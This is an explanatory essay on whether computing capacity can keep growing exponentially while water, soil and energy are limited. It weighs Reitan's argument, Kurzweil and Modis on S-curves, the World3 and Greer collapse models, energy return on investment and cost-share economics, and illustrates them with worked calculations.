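# Can information technology keep growing exponentially while water, soil and energy are limited?

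## What is the question, and which computing trends are meant?

Computing capacity has grown exponentially for decades, which means it has increased by a roughly constant percentage each year and doubled at regular intervals. Computers need electricity, water, metals and skilled labour, and they share these with farms, cities and factories. Fresh water, fertile soil and energy are all limited. The question is whether computing can keep growing at the same pace under these limits and, if it slows, whether shortages in the rest of the economy will be the cause.

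The philosopher Eric Reitan raised the question in a blog post, *Singularity Party Pooper* (12 February 2011). He had just read a Time cover article on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicts a "Singularity", a revolution in human life after machines far surpass human intelligence. Reitan was also preparing a talk for a scientific panel on what must change if a culture of growth cannot last. He was reading John Michael Greer, whose theory of collapse predicts peasants ploughing beside ruined cities at roughly the time Kurzweil expects the Singularity.

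### Reitan's argument

As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. In nature, exponential growth ends when it meets a limit, sometimes in a plateau and sometimes in a collapse.
2. Computing may have a limit of its own, such as a maximum number of transistors on a chip, or it may not.
3. Civilisation is now meeting limits in water, arable soil and energy.
4. Those limits will affect how much labour and how many natural resources flow to computing.
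5. So nobody can predict the future of computing just by extending its past curve.

Reitan concludes that new machines might arrive in time to solve the shortages, or that growth in computing might instead slow, stall and then reverse. He objects only to calling the Singularity a prediction, and describes it as speculation and great science fiction.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about labour and resources, which he supports least. He calls some effect "guaranteed" but gives neither its size nor its direction. A water shortage could draw engineers and steel out of data centres and into pipelines. It could also raise spending on computing, if farmers buy sensors and software to irrigate more precisely. The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. If a quantity doubles every two years and a crisis destroys a tenth of it, it falls less than four months behind its earlier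 trend and then keeps growing at the same rate. A shortage would end exponential growth only if it lowered the growth rate and kept it low.

Scarcity limits computing directly when computing runs short of something it uses itself, as when a utility has no power to spare for a new data centre. It limits computing indirectly when another sector runs short and draws in labour, capital or materials that computing would otherwise have had, which is known as resource diversion. Data centres do not need topsoil to run, so if soil loss ever slows computing, it will be because growing food has come to take more workers, fertiliser and machinery. A power shortage can act in both ways, by keeping a data centre from opening and by raising the cost of everything that goes into building one. Reitan says he does not know whether chips have a limit of their own. He bases his argument on the indirect limit,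 so it would hold even if computing had no limit of its own.

### Lily pads and S-curves

Reitan illustrates how exponential growth meets a limit with a lily pad one centimetre across that doubles in area every day on a pond 100 metres wide. The pond has 100 million times the area of the pad, so the pad needs about 27 days to cover it. After 20 days it covers about 1%. Three days before the end it covers an eighth of the pond, then a quarter, then half, and then it stops growing because no open water is left. A pond with twice the area would take only one more day to cover.

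His lily grows at full speed until it hits the bank. Most real growth slows down earlier, and the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that this holds for every apparent exponential. His model is the logistic curve, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. If X is the quantity, M its ceiling and α a constant that sets the steepness, then

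dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M), which gives X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the moment at which X reaches half the ceiling. While X is tiny compared with M, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1 and the growth is exponential for all practical purposes. Later the bracket shrinks towards zero and the curve flattens into an S. When the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential runs only 15% above it. At half the ceiling, the exponential is already twice as high.

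Modis bases a forecast on this. He judges that US oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a microprocessor each began to affect society seriously at between 7% and 13% of its ceiling. If computing had reached that stage when he wrote, it could grow at most about 14-fold from there. He expected transistor counts to grow less than eightfold, followed by a lull in microchip progress until about 2030.

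That forecast has not held up well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per chip in the leading AI machines rose 1.6-fold a year, which is more than tenfold in five years. Performance is not the same measure as transistor count, but a lull should show up in both. The problem is the method, because data from early in an S-curve contain almost no information about where the ceiling is. Modis himself fitted an S-curve to 2,000 years of world population, found it 23% complete, and put the uncertainty of its ceiling at up to 75% either way. His objection gives good reason to expect a ceiling for computing, but very little idea of how high it is.

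### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves. In his reply to Modis in the same volume, he says that the basic measures of an information technology's capacity and price-performance grow exponentially because they span several "paradigms", or methods of building the machine. Each paradigm starts slowly, grows explosively and levels off, and then another takes over. He calls this the "law of accelerating returns".

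Kurzweil (2007) takes his evidence from the history of computing, which moved from the machines that processed the 1890 US census to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and then integrated circuits. He describes how engineers made vacuum tubes smaller every year until they could shrink them no further. Computing kept growing with transistors, which work in a quite different way. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next. On this account the lily pad is a poor comparison, because a lily can only produce more lilies, while computing can move to a new technology. Kurzweil makes a similar point about biological S-curves in general, which he says describe organisms of fixed complexity that compete for finite local resources.

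Modis argues that a chain of S-curves can add up to one large S-curve. The stable chemical elements were discovered in four phases over three centuries, and the Italian railways spread in three waves. He suggests testing whether the large curve is near its ceiling by checking whether the small ones follow each other faster. But in his own table, the small curves last 41% as long as the longest one both when the large curve is at 20% of its ceiling and when it is at 80%, so short product cycles are as consistent with a young technology as with an old one.

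The two men disagree less than their tone suggests. Kurzweil accepts that physics sets an ultimate limit to computation and estimates that "trillions fold" improvement remains before that limit. They disagree about how far away the limit is, which past growth curves cannot show.

Neither of them fully answers the point about diverted resources. In Kurzweil's account, the approaching end of one paradigm creates "research pressure", which produces the next paradigm. That research takes engineers, laboratories and money. If a society in trouble moved those people and that money into irrigation or power stations, the old technology could reach its limits before the new one was ready. His reply that computation needs very little energy or matter per operation addresses the direct limit that resources place on computing, but not who will pay for the next paradigm.

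### What is growing, and how fast

"Exponential growth" in computing can refer to several trends. Reitan mentions the number of transistors on a chip and the speed of processors. Kurzweil rejects transistor counts as a basic measure and prefers calculations per second per constant dollar. Neither had today's estimates of total computing capacity, the trend that creates the need for power stations.

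Installed compute is the total computing capacity in operation. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the capacity of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It inferred quarterly chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports, converted each type of chip into equivalents of one Nvidia H100, and fitted an exponential to the result. The fit is based on chips sold, not chips in use, and ignores chips that wear out, but both errors are small while the total grows this fast. The total passed 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, and these need over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

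Growth has recently been slower than the average since 2022. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The 2.5-fold rate, a doubling every nine months, is therefore the better guide to the pace in late 2026. Useful output may be growing faster than raw capacity. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as the number of operations that the chips can perform.

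Training compute is the number of calculations used to train an AI model. Our World in Data (2026), using Epoch AI's database, reports that it has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010 for notable models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at about 940 septillion calculations. For the leading language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of about fivefold a year since 2020. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no compute figure. This trend has to slow at some point even if nothing runs short. If training compute grows fivefold a year while the world's chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, the share of that capacity used by the largest training runs will double every year, unless developers also let them run for longer.

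Energy efficiency is the number of operations per unit of energy. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) reports that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since mid-2024, and the largest power capacity every ten. Energy efficiency must therefore have risen by about 43% a year. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while its power capacity tripled, which implies a slightly smaller gain of about a third.

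Price-performance is the amount of computation that a fixed sum buys. In 2007 Kurzweil said it was doubling every year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares the falling cost of AI with that of older technologies and finds that the cost of AI is falling six times faster than the price of compute. This implies that price-performance doubles more slowly than Kurzweil said, but how much more slowly depends on what "six times faster" means. If it is a ratio of logarithmic rates, the usual way to compare exponential trends, computation gets about 35% cheaper each year and price-performance doubles in about 19 months. If it is a ratio of yearly percentage falls, computation gets only about 15% cheaper each year and the doubling takes about four years.

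Moore's law describes the growth of transistor density. In 1965 the chip engineer Gordon Moore put the doubling time for the number of transistors on a chip at one year, and by 1975 he had lengthened it to two. Modis confirms the two-year doubling for Intel's processors from the early 1970s to about 2010. For more recent years, the 1.6-fold annual gain in performance per AI chip is a rough guide to progress in transistor density, though larger chips and better designs also contribute to that gain.

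Cost per capability, the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test, changes fastest. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured it on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill and found that it had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model scored as well for 0.04 cents per question.

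The 13-fold figure is an average of rates that vary widely. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 75-fold a year just after a score is first reached and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Earlier estimates, which *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects, range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold for some levels of performance. All these figures are based on the prices customers pay. As the reader Nils Lehr objected in a comment on the Epoch AI article, investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may account for some of the fall.

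Algorithms account for much of the difference between this trend and the others. Kurzweil cites an older example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, in which a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

| Trend | Change per year | Time to double (or halve) | More physical inputs each year? |
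|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | 2.5-fold now; 3.3-fold on average since 2022 | 7 to 9 months | Yes |
| Training compute | 4.3- to 5-fold | 5 to 6 months | Yes |
| Energy efficiency | 1.3- to 1.4-fold | 23 to 29 months | No |
| Price-performance | about 1.5-fold (from logarithmic rates) | about 19 months | No |
| Transistor density | 1.4-fold (1970s to about 2010) | 24 months | No |
| Cost per capability | falls 13-fold | about 3 months | No |

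The last column follows from what each trend counts. Installed compute and training compute are totals, and at current rates they grow much faster than chips improve, so builders have to add more chips and more power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold. At the record data centres, extra power accounts for about 70% of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) and better efficiency for the rest.

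The other four trends are ratios. A chip can do more per watt or per dollar than its predecessor without weighing more or drawing more current. Improving these ratios still takes research and new factories, so diverting labour and capital could slow progress, but it doesn't take a larger share of the world's electricity every year. If the power available to computing stopped growing, owners could still replace old chips with more efficient ones, and capacity would rise by perhaps 40% a year for as long as efficiency kept improving. That would be a severe slowdown from 2.5-fold, but growth would still be exponential.

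### Stocks and flows

The limited resources also differ in kind. Oil is a stock, a finite amount that shrinks as we burn it. Sunlight and rain are flows, which arrive at a certain rate, and using all of today's supply doesn't reduce tomorrow's. Topsoil renews itself, but so slowly that a farmer who loses it faces a shrinking stock.

A stock runs out much sooner when use grows exponentially. If it would last T years at today's rate of use, and use grows continuously at a rate g, it lasts only ln(1 + gT)/g years. A hundred-year supply lasts about 30 years when use grows by 7% a year, and a supply ten times as large lasts about 61. But the usable size of a stock also depends on extraction techniques. Shale drilling made large amounts of US oil accessible after Modis had fitted his S-curve to the country's production.

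A flow limits how fast a resource can be used, but not the total used over time. Use that grows to this limit levels off, as on the lily pond, and can stay there indefinitely. Use that depends on a stock can overshoot, because people may keep increasing it until little remains, and then it has to fall. So the plateau in Reitan's first premise roughly corresponds to a flow, and the collapse to a stock. Many real supplies combine the two. Rain refills an aquifer, for example, but farmers who pump faster than it refills are drawing down a stock, and their wells can deliver plenty of water for years before they run dry.

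## How could scarcity of basic resources draw labour and capital away from computing?

As a society uses up its resources, it needs more people and machines to obtain each unit, because it has to drill deeper, mine poorer ores and farm worse land. Reitan took it for granted that this labour and capital would be diverted from other uses. The best-known model of this diversion is World3, a computer simulation of the world economy from 1900 to 2100. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it for the Club of Rome, a private association, and published the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

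The World3 model links population, industrial capital, farming, nonrenewable resources and pollution. It has no separate computing sector, but it can show how a shortage reduces the industrial output left for new machinery and buildings of every sort, which would include chip factories and data centres.

### The diversion loop in World3

In *Update to limits to growth* (2020), Gaya Herrington describes a loop in which industry has to divert more and more of its capital to extracting nonrenewable resources as they run down. That leaves less for food production, services and reinvestment in industry. All of these decline, and then population does too.

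The model's technical book of 1974 gives the equations, which WorldDynamics, a modern software version of World3, lists in full. Industrial output comes only from the capital that is not busy obtaining resources:

output = capital × (1 − share of capital obtaining resources) × utilisation / capital–output ratio

Utilisation is the fraction of capital in use, and the capital–output ratio is the amount of capital it takes to produce one unit of output a year. Industry then reinvests whatever output the other uses leave over:

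investment share = 1 − farming share − services share − consumption share

The share of capital that goes to obtaining resources depends on how much of the original stock remains:

| Nonrenewable resources left | Share of industrial capital spent on obtaining them |
|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 10% | 90% |

A separate table sets farming's share of industrial output. The share is 10% when food per person matches what people at that income would want, and 20% when it is half that amount. A similar rule sets the share for services.

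A short calculation shows how the two diversions combine. Wolfram, a software company that offers its own version of World3, sets the capital–output ratio at three years, the consumption share at 43% and the life of industrial capital at 14 years. If all capital is in use and services get their normal 10%, industrial capital grows at these yearly rates:

| Share of capital obtaining resources | Food at the wanted level | Food at half that level |
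|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | −1.0% | −2.6% |

A rise in the resource share from 5% to 20% cuts industry's growth by almost half, and a food shortage on top of that stops it completely. About 7% of all capital wears out every year regardless of output, so a moderate fall in output greatly reduces what is left for expansion. A lasting diversion is worse than a one-off loss because industry grows by reinvesting its own output, so the diversion lowers its growth rate.

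### Objections to World3

In World3's equations, resources have the first claim, followed by farming, services and consumption, and new industrial capital gets the remainder. Donella Meadows, who helped make the model, later listed this way of treating investment among the assumptions she doubted most. The order matters a great deal for computing because no investor in World3 can outbid a farmer or a mining company for steel. Real investors in data centres could, depending on prices, which the model leaves out.

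Many critics have attacked World3's single stock of "nonrenewable resources". The energy scholar Vaclav Smil objected that it lumps together liquid oil, which is limited but easy to replace with other fuels, and phosphate rock, which is immensely abundant but has no substitute. The table above would have to apply to both. International Futures' *Resources and Reserves* describes a global model that instead tracks oil, gas and coal separately. It makes the capital needed per unit of energy inversely proportional to the amount left, so that requirement doubles when half the resource is gone. If extraction took 5% of capital at the start and demand stayed constant, the share would reach 20% when a quarter of the resource remained. In World3 the share at that point is about 60%.

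Much of the result therefore depends on how steep the table is. World3's makers later flattened it. For a scenario with twice the original resources, Wolfram uses a table in which the share stays at 5% until only a fifth of the stock remains and reaches 10% when a tenth remains. With those numbers, diversion into mining and drilling hardly matters for most of the resource's life. According to Herrington, World3 still collapses when resources are doubled, but from pollution. Pollution makes farmland less fertile in the model, so food production can still divert output from industry even when metals and fuels are plentiful.

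Economists objected most to how World3 treats prices and technology. Carl Kaysen (1972) and Robert Solow (1973) pointed out that scarcity raises prices, which gives people a reason to find substitutes and save materials. World3 contains no such mechanism. Its makers replied that they had also run scenarios with technical progress far above historical rates, and that output still declined unless society also changed its priorities. Herrington describes one of these scenarios, "comprehensive technology", in which the cost of the new technology eventually leaves too little for other uses.

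That reply only partly answers the critics. In the comprehensive technology scenario, the world avoids a collapse and suffers a moderate decline, which supports much of the critics' argument. The modellers also chose the rate of technical progress themselves, so the scenario cannot show how strongly people would respond to a shortage. Newer models have not solved this problem. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), which presents a minimal model of resource depletion and waste, lists substitution, trade, adaptation and technological change among its omissions.

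*The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) reports that defenders also consider the model robust because most runs end in collapse under varying assumptions. The systems researcher Graham Turner repeated runs in which critics had changed a few parameters and found that the trajectories shifted but still showed overshoot and collapse. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on any single parameter. But all the runs use the same equations, so their agreement cannot rule out the objection that the equations omit the most important response.

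### Comparisons with data

Turner compared World3 with real data in 2008, 2012 and 2014. Each time, the data most closely matched "business as usual", the scenario in which resource depletion causes a collapse. Herrington repeated the comparison with data available in 2019, using the 2004 version of the model and ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. This time, the scenario with doubled resources and the one with comprehensive technology fitted best. Business as usual fitted less well, and the "stabilized world" scenario, the only one without a serious decline, fitted worst.

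Herrington's result weakens the case that depletion will draw labour and capital away from computing, since resources don't run out first in either of the two best-fitting scenarios. Industrial and food output still stop growing within a decade or two in both. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), she writes that she knows of no other model that has forecast so accurately over several decades. She also notes that for several variables the scenarios separate clearly only after 2020, which limits what the good fit can prove. As with S-curve forecasts, a model can match fifty years of growth and still be wrong about what ends it.

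Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and fitted the model to data from the last 50 years. They varied 35 parameters one after another and kept the values that brought the simulation closest to the data. This reduced the total error by 18% compared with business as usual. The new run starts with 30% more nonrenewable resources, but their depletion again causes the collapse, between 2024 and 2030.

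There are strong reasons to discount that date. The recalibration improved the fit for industrial output and pollution but made it slightly worse for nonrenewable resources, the sector that causes the collapse. Nebel and colleagues had to use fossil fuel consumption as a stand-in for that sector because nobody knows the size of the world's total stock. They say that the timing of the peaks is unreliable, and that the model's relationships hold only while the curves are rising, since a society in crisis would reorganise. By late 2026 almost half of their forecast window has passed, and computing capacity is still growing about 2.5-fold a year. The predicted decline has not yet reached computing, but this does not refute the forecast, because computing is too small a part of world industry to indicate total industrial output.

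### Greer's theory of catabolic collapse

In World3 the trouble starts with resources. Greer gives equal weight to the cost of keeping up what a society has already built. In the essay that Reitan had read, he treats the recession of the time as the first step in the decline of the United States. The theory behind it is in Greer's paper *How Civilizations Fall* (2005), which has four elements:

- **Resources** are things in nature that a society can exploit but has not yet extracted. Greer includes people outside the workforce and discoveries that researchers have yet to make.
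- **Capital** is everything already in use and still usable, such as fields, buildings, workers, institutions and technical knowledge.
- **Waste** is whatever has become useless, including pollution, worn-out tools and lost information.
- **Production** combines resources and capital to make new capital, and creates waste along the way.

Capital turns into waste both when people use it and when they do not, as when stored food spoils. Greer calls the production needed to replace all of these losses "maintenance production". If C(p) is the new capital produced in a given period and M(p) the maintenance production, then

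C(p) > M(p) means expansion,
C(p) = M(p) means a steady state,
C(p) < M(p) means contraction.

Expansion reinforces itself because new capital helps to produce more capital, but a larger stock of capital also needs more maintenance. Eventually, either maintenance needs catch up with production or resources run short. Greer measures the pressure on a resource by dividing its rate of use, d(R), by its rate of replenishment, r(R), which includes new discoveries and substitutes. When the ratio is above one, the resource is being depleted, and the society must use ever more capital to get the same production. For the society as a whole, he uses the ratio of the most depleted essential resource.

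The course of a contraction depends on that ratio. In an example with invented numbers, a society has 100 units of capital, loses a tenth of it every year, and produces new capital equal to 0.9 times the square root of its stock. It produces 9 units and loses 10, so its capital shrinks. At 81 units it produces 8.1 and loses 8.1, and the decline stops. Greer calls this kind of decline a maintenance crisis. It stops because losses fall in proportion to capital, while a steady supply of resources keeps production from falling as fast.

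Now suppose the society is also depleting its resources, and that by the time it reaches 81 units the factor of 0.9 has dropped to 0.72. It then produces only 6.5 units and loses 8.1, which is a wider gap than at the start, and the new balance is at about 52 units. If the society keeps drawing on the depleted resource, the balance will have fallen again before it gets there. This is a depletion crisis, and it can end in "catabolic collapse", in which most capital turns to waste. Greer does not think collapse is inevitable. The society can still find a new balance if falling production brings resource use back below replenishment, or if it gives up enough unproductive capital early.

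Greer's historical cases follow this division. Imperial China went through repeated maintenance crises but recovered, because its farming did not exhaust its soils. The lowland Maya exhausted theirs and abandoned scores of cities over about two centuries. Rome had paid for its expansion with the wealth of conquered peoples, and once it ran out of profitable conquests it could not afford its own upkeep. The eastern half survived for almost another thousand years, which Greer attributes to its separation from the west, which brought in a third as much revenue and had more than twice as much northern frontier to defend.

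The Roman case is the most useful one for computing because a society in contraction can choose what to give up. The theory's only rule for that choice is that shedding unproductive capital helps. Keeping computing running is a way out of the crisis if it helps to produce food and power. If it mostly serves entertainment and advertising, it looks more like a frontier province, which the society might do better to give up. Computing hardware also needs frequent replacement. If a chip lasts five years, owners must replace a fifth of their stock every year to keep capacity level, compared with 7% for the industrial capital in World3. If chip production stopped, total capacity would fall noticeably within a few years.

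Greer acknowledges the theory's main weakness, its use of one variable for all resources. He calls this a "radical oversimplification" but defends it because it makes large patterns visible and lets one model apply to very different societies. He also says that prediction would take quantitative work he has not attempted. Without such work, the theory is hard to test, because almost any decline looks afterwards like a society that failed to meet its maintenance needs. The theory also assumes that discovery and substitution bring diminishing returns, so that replenishment falls towards its natural rate. This is plausible for oil, but the natural rate for sunlight is already far above human use. A society that ran on solar power could fail to maintain its panels, but the resulting crisis would come from poor maintenance rather than depletion.

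Greer wrote partly in answer to the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, whose book *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) attributes collapse to the way societies are organised. Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists and infrastructure, and that each addition brings less benefit than the one before. When the returns turn negative, people gain by living in a simpler society, and the complex one breaks down within a few decades. Greer objects that Tainter's own dates show much longer collapses, about 100 years for the Hittite empire, 310 for the western Roman empire and 550 for medieval Mesopotamia. He also points out that Rome fell in stages, each only temporarily stable, and that Britain after Rome was poorer and more chaotic than before the conquest, so it had clearly not just returned to a level it could sustain.

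Greer explains the timing better, but Tainter adds another way computing could lose engineers. If power grids, supply chains and regulations need ever more specialists to keep them working, those specialists are unavailable to design chips, even while fuel and ore remain plentiful.

### Net energy

Energy analysts put the argument about diversion into one ratio. Energy return on investment, or EROI, is the energy that a source delivers divided by the energy spent to obtain it. The fraction left for everything else is

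1 − 1/EROI.

At an energy return of 20, society keeps 95% of the energy for other uses. At 5 it keeps 80%, and at 2 only half. The share falls faster as the return gets lower. Halving the return from 20 to 10 reduces the share by 5 percentage points, but halving it from 4 to 2 reduces the share by 25. World3's table follows a similar pattern. If its capital shares were energy shares, they would correspond to a return of 20 with 60% of resources remaining, 5 with 40% and 2 with 30%.

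Estimates of actual returns differ mainly because analysts measure at different points. A team led by Paul Brockway estimated in *Nature Energy* in 2019 that fossil fuels return about 30 units of energy for each unit spent when measured at the mine or well, but only about 6, and falling, when measured as the petrol and electricity people use. After subtracting the energy spent on production, society keeps 97% by the first measure and 83% by the second. Wind turbines and solar panels deliver electricity directly, so the second measure gives a fairer comparison, and it put fossil fuel returns much closer to those of renewables than people had assumed. Estimates for wind and solar are lower when they include batteries and backup plants.

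Nebel and colleagues cite Turner, who treats the steady decline in the return from oil as a sign of depletion. But this decline matters to society as a whole only as long as nothing replaces oil. Greer argued in his essay that every attempt to replace fossil fuels on a large scale had run into "crippling problems of scale". A reader of *Singularity Party Pooper* answered that the real problem was price, because fossil fuels were cheap and nobody paid for the damage they did. *Singularity > Climate Change > Peak Oil > Financial Crisis*, an article on the website Resilience, describes modern wind, solar and nuclear power as good sources with high net energy. If the reader and the article are right, the falling return from oil is a burden of the transition to other sources, and that burden will not grow indefinitely.

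Defenders of one-resource models can also use EROI to better answer the criticism that they treat all resources as one. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that extremely advanced technology could reduce the various resource limits to a single limit on energy, which would then serve as a common measure for all of them. Further growth would then depend on sources such as nuclear fusion, and on whether fusion can return far more energy than it takes. This argument applies to a distant future, though, because a farmer who lacks phosphate today cannot use electricity instead.

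The philosopher Kent Peacock applied these ideas to the "intelligence explosion", the hypothesis that machines will rapidly design ever more intelligent machines. In 2017 he argued that Kurzweil and others greatly underestimate both how much technological development depends on a healthy biosphere and the imminent dangers of carbon emissions and species loss. He wanted work on information technology to continue, but thought it reckless to count on hypothetical advances in AI to get humanity through an ecological bottleneck, and preferred to rely on human ingenuity. By his argument, even if advanced AI could solve ecological problems, it would have to arrive before those problems damaged the economy that builds it. AI has advanced a great deal since he wrote, which makes its arrival in time look less unlikely, but technological development still depends on a healthy biosphere.

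*The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor to achieve the point* (2014) makes the related claim that civilisations collapse when they keep growing beyond their energy budget, and presents this as an obstacle to the Singularity. Its evidence on complexity is thin because it relies on the file sizes of cities built in the computer game *SimCity 3000*, which rise in proportion to the cities' populations.

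### How much diversion would end exponential growth?

Suppose that the share of capital spent on obtaining resources rises from 5% to 20%, as it does in World3 when the remaining stock falls from 60% to 40%. The capital left for everything else drops from 95% of the total to 80%, a cut of about 16%. Suppose also that computing takes the same proportional cut, and that price-performance improves by 40% a year, slightly less than the estimate given earlier. The smaller budget then buys as much computation as the old one after

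ln(0.95/0.80) / ln(1.4) ≈ 0.5 years.

A diversion this large would be a historic crisis for the rest of the economy, but six months of progress in computing would make up for it. If the share diverted rose to 50%, the delay would be about two years, and at 90% it would be almost seven.

A diversion that kept growing would do more harm, but it would have to grow very fast to reduce purchases of computation. With price-performance improving by 40% a year, people would buy less computation each year only if their spending on it fell by more than 29% a year. In World3, the share of capital used to obtain resources rises from 20% to 50% as the remaining stock falls from 40% to 30% of its original size. If that took ten years, the capital left for other uses would shrink by less than 5% a year. If spending on computation shrank at the same rate, purchases of computation would still grow by about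 34% a year.

The present pace of growth is much easier to stop. To expand capacity 2.5-fold a year with chips that improve by 40% a year, buyers have to spend nearly 80% more every year. Even without shortages, they cannot do that for long, because spending on computing would soon exceed the output of the whole economy. A resource crisis might end this boom sooner by making capital scarce, and people might then blame the shortage for a slowdown that was coming anyway.

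The calculation assumes a fixed 40% annual improvement, but drawing labour and capital away from computing could also slow the research behind that improvement. If the rate fell to 30%, a fixed budget would after ten years buy less than half the computation it would have bought at 40%, and the gap would keep widening. Losing 16% of the budget, by contrast, delays growth by six months only once. A shortage that drew away a few thousand chip researchers could therefore do more lasting damage than one that diverted much more money from buying finished chips.

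Better price-performance cannot make up for a breakdown of supply. If chip factories lost power or could not get even one essential material, production would stop however cheap computation had become. A short stoppage would only cause a delay, but a long one could destroy what Greer calls information capital. Experienced engineers would move to other work, suppliers would close, and whoever restarted production would have to relearn part of the craft before price-performance could improve again.

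## When a resource becomes scarce, which sector gives way?

In a market, unlike in World3, the price of a scarce resource rises until some buyers use less of it or go out of business. Buyers who spend a large share of their costs on the resource usually give way first. Computing has an advantage because electricity and water are a small part of its costs. Scarcity still affects it, though, because people who pay more for food and fuel have less money left for computing.

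### Why a small cost share protects a buyer

Companies want electricity only for what they can make with it. Economists call this derived demand. Alfred Marshall explained in 1890 why such demand depends on an input's cost share, its fraction of a product's total cost. His example was plasterers, whose wages are such a small part of the cost of a house that builders would pay them much more before building fewer houses.

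John Hicks later gave this reasoning a mathematical form. If the other inputs stay at the same price, a 1% rise in the price of one input reduces purchases of it by roughly

sη + (1 − s)σ per cent,

where s is the input's cost share, η is the percentage fall in sales when the final product becomes 1% dearer, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another in production. The first term covers customers who buy less of the product, and the second covers producers who switch to other inputs.

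Hicks found an exception to Marshall's rule. A small share of costs protects purchases of an input only if η is larger than σ, because producers will drop an input they can easily replace, however little it costs them. This exception matters more to power companies than to computing. A data centre that saves electricity with better chips buys less power, but the saving does not reduce the amount of computation it can sell. Its sales fall only by the first term, sη.

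If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of AI computing, doubling the price of electricity raises the total cost by 10%. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), which adds an AI sector to a model of the world's energy economy, tests price elasticities of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. With these values, a 10% price rise would reduce demand for AI computing by about 2%, 6% or 11%. At the present growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, even the 11% loss would be made up in about six weeks.

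Electricity makes up close to a tenth of the cost of owning and running an AI chip. The world's AI chips are equivalent to 15 million H100s and need roughly 10 gigawatts, so each H100 equivalent uses about 5,800 kilowatt-hours a year. US industry pays 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026). At 7 cents, the electricity costs about $410 a year. If the chip and its share of the server cost $25,000 and last five years, the hardware costs $5,000 a year, and electricity is about 8% of the combined cost. Including buildings and staff would lower that share, and cheaper chips would raise it.

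*Photons = Tokens* puts the electricity bill for US AI in 2028 at roughly $23 billion, a small fraction of the revenue it expects. It also argues that this power is too cheap, because public investment and subsidies from other customers keep industrial rates below the full cost to society. Even if the price doubled, the bill would be only about $46 billion.

An aluminium smelter is in a much weaker position. It uses around 14,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity to make a tonne of metal, which costs nearly $1,000 at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If aluminium sells for $2,500 a tonne, electricity accounts for about 40% of the price. Aluminium is a standard metal sold on a world market, so the smelter cannot charge more when its local electricity becomes more expensive. If its other costs come to $1,400 a tonne, it loses money once electricity costs more than about 8 cents. The owner of an AI chip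 has already paid for the hardware and will keep it running as long as it earns more than its electricity costs. If the chip earns $5,400 a year, just enough to cover the costs above, the owner will keep running it until electricity reaches about 93 cents.

So if the two bid for the same power, the smelter closes long before the data centre does. But the 93 cents applies only to chips already bought. An investor planning a new data centre also has to recover the cost of the hardware, and would give up at a much lower price. Expensive power therefore threatens the growth of computing well before it threatens existing capacity.

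A sector's ability to pay helps it only where price decides who gets the resource. Many regulators hold electricity prices down and connect new customers in order of application. In an emergency, a government may cut off data centres to keep hospitals and homes supplied, whatever the owners offer to pay.

### How a scarce resource takes a larger share of income

Cost shares do not stay fixed as a shortage gets worse. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If R is the amount of a resource, X the amount of everything else used in production and a the weight of the resource, output is

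Y = [aR^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

In a competitive market, each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output. The incomes of the two inputs are then in the ratio

income of R / income of X = a/(1 − a) × (R/X)^((σ−1)/σ).

When σ is above one, the exponent is positive, so a resource's share of total spending falls as it becomes scarcer. When σ equals one, the shares stay constant. When σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so the scarce resource's share rises.

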